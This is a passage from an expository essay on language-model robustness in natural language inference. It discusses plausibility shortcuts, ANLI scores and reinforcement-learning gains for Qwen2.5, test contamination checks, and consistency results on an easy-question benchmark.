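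These results support a limited reply to the sceptics. By 2022 a large prompted model relied less on the known shortcuts than the fine-tuned models of 2019 had. This experiment doesn't show whether the original GPT-3 was equally robust.

### Sentences that are hard to believe

Another shortcut is to ignore a sentence's structure and answer from what usually happens in the world. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests for this with sentences that contain nested clauses, at six levels of complexity. Some sentences describe plausible events and others implausible ones, and a reader who follows the grammar should do about equally well on both.

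The table shows results for a version of Anthropic's Claude at the highest complexity. The scores without reasoning are calculated from the gains given in the paper.

| Questions | Sentences | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Plausible | 80.9 | 94.6 |
| Easy | Implausible | 43.0 | 91.9 |
| Hard | Plausible | 18.0 | 58.8 |
| Hard | Implausible | 15.6 | 60.8 |

When Claude answered the easy questions directly, its accuracy was 38 points lower on the implausible sentences, evidently because it was relying on plausibility. When it reasoned first, the difference shrank to less than three points. This is some of the clearest evidence on the whole question, and it supports both sides. A model far stronger than GPT-3 still relied heavily on the shortcut, but it could mostly avoid doing so when it reasoned through the sentence first.

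Accuracy on the hard questions stayed at about 60% even with reasoning, which the paper presents as evidence of basic limits in processing structure. That conclusion may be too strong, because people also lose track of deeply nested sentences. A low score on the hardest ones doesn't by itself show that models read differently from people.

### ANLI scores since 2024

In November 2024, Madaan and colleagues still called ANLI the most challenging of their five inference tests, and even Llama 3.1 405B scored below 70% on R3. Scores for later models are harder to find. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) notes that developers now concentrate on general reasoning tests such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and that few report results on particular NLI datasets. Most of the recent ANLI scores are for open models much weaker than the strongest models of 2026.

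The fullest set comes from Miralles-González and colleagues, who tested the Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers. Their training worked as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same item, each with its own reasoning.
2. A program rewards the answers that end in the correct label.
3. Training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely.
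4. A penalty keeps the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

They used only items from ANLI's R3 training set that the 7-billion-parameter model had got wrong. This is adversarial filtering again, but applied to the training data, with the test sets unchanged.

| Qwen2.5 | R1 before | R2 before | R3 before | R1 after | R2 after | R3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 67.4 | 58.4 | 53.6 | 75.2 | 62.4 | 59.5 |
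| 14 billion | 73.2 | 63.9 | 56.8 | 78.3 | 66.9 | 62.2 |
| 32 billion | 79.8 | 70.8 | 66.1 | 83.9 | 75.1 | 72.2 |

The largest of these models has less than a fifth of GPT-3's parameters. Before the extra training, it already scored 26 points higher on R3 than GPT-3 did few-shot. After the training, it passed the best score that OthersideAI got from GPT-4 in 2023. On R1, it came within about two points of the rate at which ANLI's verifiers agreed with the writers. On R3, it was about 12 points short of that rate, which was 83.9%.

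Training on ANLI taught at least the largest model more than the habits of ANLI's writers, as its scores on other tests show. Miralles-González and colleagues tested models of three sizes on 13 test sets, including the three ANLI rounds. Training on R3 lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on five of them, the 14-billion-parameter model's on three and the 32-billion-parameter model's on only one, the constituent items in HANS. The largest model gained between three and six points on each part of NLI Diagnostic, a small set of hand-written pairs sorted by the skill they require. So the larger the model, the more of what it learned from ANLI carried over to other kinds of inference. This pattern is evidence against the idea that bigger models merely find better shortcuts, though three sizes from one family are a small sample.

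The results on Counter-NLI are less reassuring. This benchmark consists of SNLI items in which people revised either the premise or the hypothesis, so that cues in one sentence no longer give away the label. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 85.0% on SNLI and 77.4% on Counter-NLI before training, and 90.2% and 81.3% afterwards. The gap between the two tests grew slightly, from 7.6 points to about 9. The revised items may just be harder, but some of the SNLI score may also still come from cues.

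Much smaller models now beat GPT-3 on R3 as well. In *The ROI of Small Examples*, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) tested six instruction-tuned models. They reported macro-F1, the average of the scores for each label, which is usually close to accuracy when the labels are equally common. With no examples in the prompt, three models of about 4 billion parameters scored between 45.5 and 47.0, and three larger ones, including the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, scored between 60.0 and 61.5. The best score with examples was 66.8, from Gemma 3 with 24 examples.

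The same experiment suggests that ANLI's format is no longer a major obstacle. The best choice of examples raised the six models' scores by 11 to 24 points on *Beat the AI*, an adversarially built reading test that requires short answers from a passage, but by only two to seven points on R3. GPT-3 may have had trouble working out the task from an ANLI prompt, but these models seem to manage that and still get a third or more of the items wrong.

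Fine-tuned models have improved too. The text-reading model in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* has only 0.8 billion parameters, about twice as many as RoBERTa-large. A version that saw only graphs scored 44.9% on R3, about the same as RoBERTa's 44.4%, and the text version scored at least nine points higher. The modest difference in size is unlikely to explain all of that improvement. Better pretraining has also made small models better at this task, so parameter counts probably don't explain the whole rise in scores since 2020.

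### Whether models had seen the test

Nie and colleagues released ANLI publicly in 2019, so later models may have been trained on it. A model trained on the test items and their labels can get them right from memory. If only the training items were included, the model still has to work out the test items, but it has practised on similar ones and may have learned the habits of the people who wrote them.

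Instruction tuning makes the second kind of exposure likely. ANLI was one of the datasets in Google's FLAN collection, so anyone who tunes a model on the full collection is training it on ANLI. The scores in this account are therefore not equally exposed:

| Scores | Possible exposure to ANLI |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | OpenAI's overlap check found no sign of a higher score |
| FLAN on NLI | None from its instruction tuning |
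| Megatron-Turing, PaLM, Falcon-180B, Llama 3.1 405B | Copies of ANLI in web text |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3, Phi-4 | Web text and undisclosed instruction data |
| Qwen2.5 after reinforcement learning | Deliberate training on R3's training items |

Practice on the training items probably can't explain the recent scores on its own. RoBERTa had trained on all of them and scored below 50% on R3. It reached 43% when it could see only the hypotheses, which suggests roughly how well a model of that kind could score from the writers' habits alone. A larger model might gain more from those habits. Still, training on R3 raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's score by only six points, and some of that improvement carried over to tests with different writers.

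Memorisation of the test items is harder to rule out. Madaan and colleagues looked for it in the two models they had trained themselves, since they knew exactly what text those models had seen. They scored each test item by how much of it consisted of eight-token sequences that also occurred in the training data, then compared accuracy on the full test with accuracy on the items that had little overlap. A model that had memorised answers should have done noticeably better on the full test, but they found virtually no difference on any of the inference tests.

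The method has particular trouble with ANLI. Almost every item shares at least one such sequence with the training data, probably because the contexts come from public texts such as Wikipedia. A strict cut-off leaves too few clean items for a fair comparison, and a loose one counts partly copied items as clean. The check also covers only two models, so it doesn't show what was in the training data for Qwen2.5 or GPT-4. Miralles-González and colleagues warn that test items leaking into large, undisclosed training sets make comparisons between model families unreliable. They put more trust in comparisons between versions of the same model.

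The order of the scores is weak evidence against memorisation. All three rounds became public together, so a model that had memorised the test sets should do about equally well on each. Before its extra training, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 80%, 71% and 66%. Its scores fell with each round, as RoBERTa's had in 2019.

A more direct check is to reword the items and test again. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) did this for MMLU with six models. It classed 13.8% of the questions as contaminated, and accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 points when the questions were reworded, and by 19.8 points in law. If ANLI scores were also inflated by about 7 points on average, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 would still be close to 60% on R3 before its extra training, far above GPT-3. But the MMLU result is a reason not to equate a high score with robust inference.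 Whether a model loses those points because it had memorised the old wording or because it is sensitive to wording in general, its answer depended on something other than the content of the question.

### Consistency on easy questions

A newer benchmark, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), focuses on that kind of dependence. It collects 544 questions that most people can answer but that had given leading models trouble. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

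The Google researchers wrote new questions and tried each one four times on five models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They kept a question only if at least one of those twenty answers was wrong. It also had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising when a strong model failed it. In total, 321 questions met all the conditions. The finished test has 136 families of four closely related questions, and the researchers built each family from one question that had passed.

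This filter is much less strict than ANLI's, because one wrong answer in twenty tries was enough for a question to pass. A question that all five models answered correctly 95% of the time would still pass about 64% of the time, because 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64. Scores should therefore be far higher than on a new round of ANLI, and a high score is weaker evidence of progress than it would be there.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and scored them in several ways. These are the results for the best five:

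| Measure | Best five models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Right on a family when four tries are allowed | 100% |
| Right on a family every time, across repeats and variants | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

The single-try scores are evidence against sweeping scepticism. GPT-3 scored close to chance on ANLI, but the best models of 2026 correctly answered nearly all of a set of questions that researchers had picked partly because models of that year sometimes failed them.

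The 100% result means that none of the five models failed completely on any family. Being right once in four tries is a low bar, especially on a question with few possible answers, so some of these successes may be luck. Still, the models seem to have had the abilities the test requires but to have used them unreliably.

Of these scores, consistency best supports the sceptic's case. On average, the best models got at least one repeat or variant wrong in about one in seven question families. Marcus and Davis's complaint that nobody can know in advance which wording will work still applies to these models, though to a much smaller share of questions. It applies fully to some of the cheaper models. The least consistent model in the paper's main comparison was right every time on only 18.6% of the families, although it could get nearly all of them right with retries.

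The errors also cluster in particular families of questions. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it should get all sixteen answers in a family right (four questions, four tries each) only about 61% of the time, since 0.97^16 ≈ 0.61. The best five models averaged 86%, so they have specific weak spots as well as occasional random errors.

Most of those weak spots have little to do with inference from text. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers across the models, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text and symbols. Only two of the 136 families test causal and counterfactual reasoning, and four test common sense about the physical world. The 85.8% is good evidence that the best models are still unreliable on some things people find easy, but it does not estimate how often they draw a wrong conclusion from a passage.
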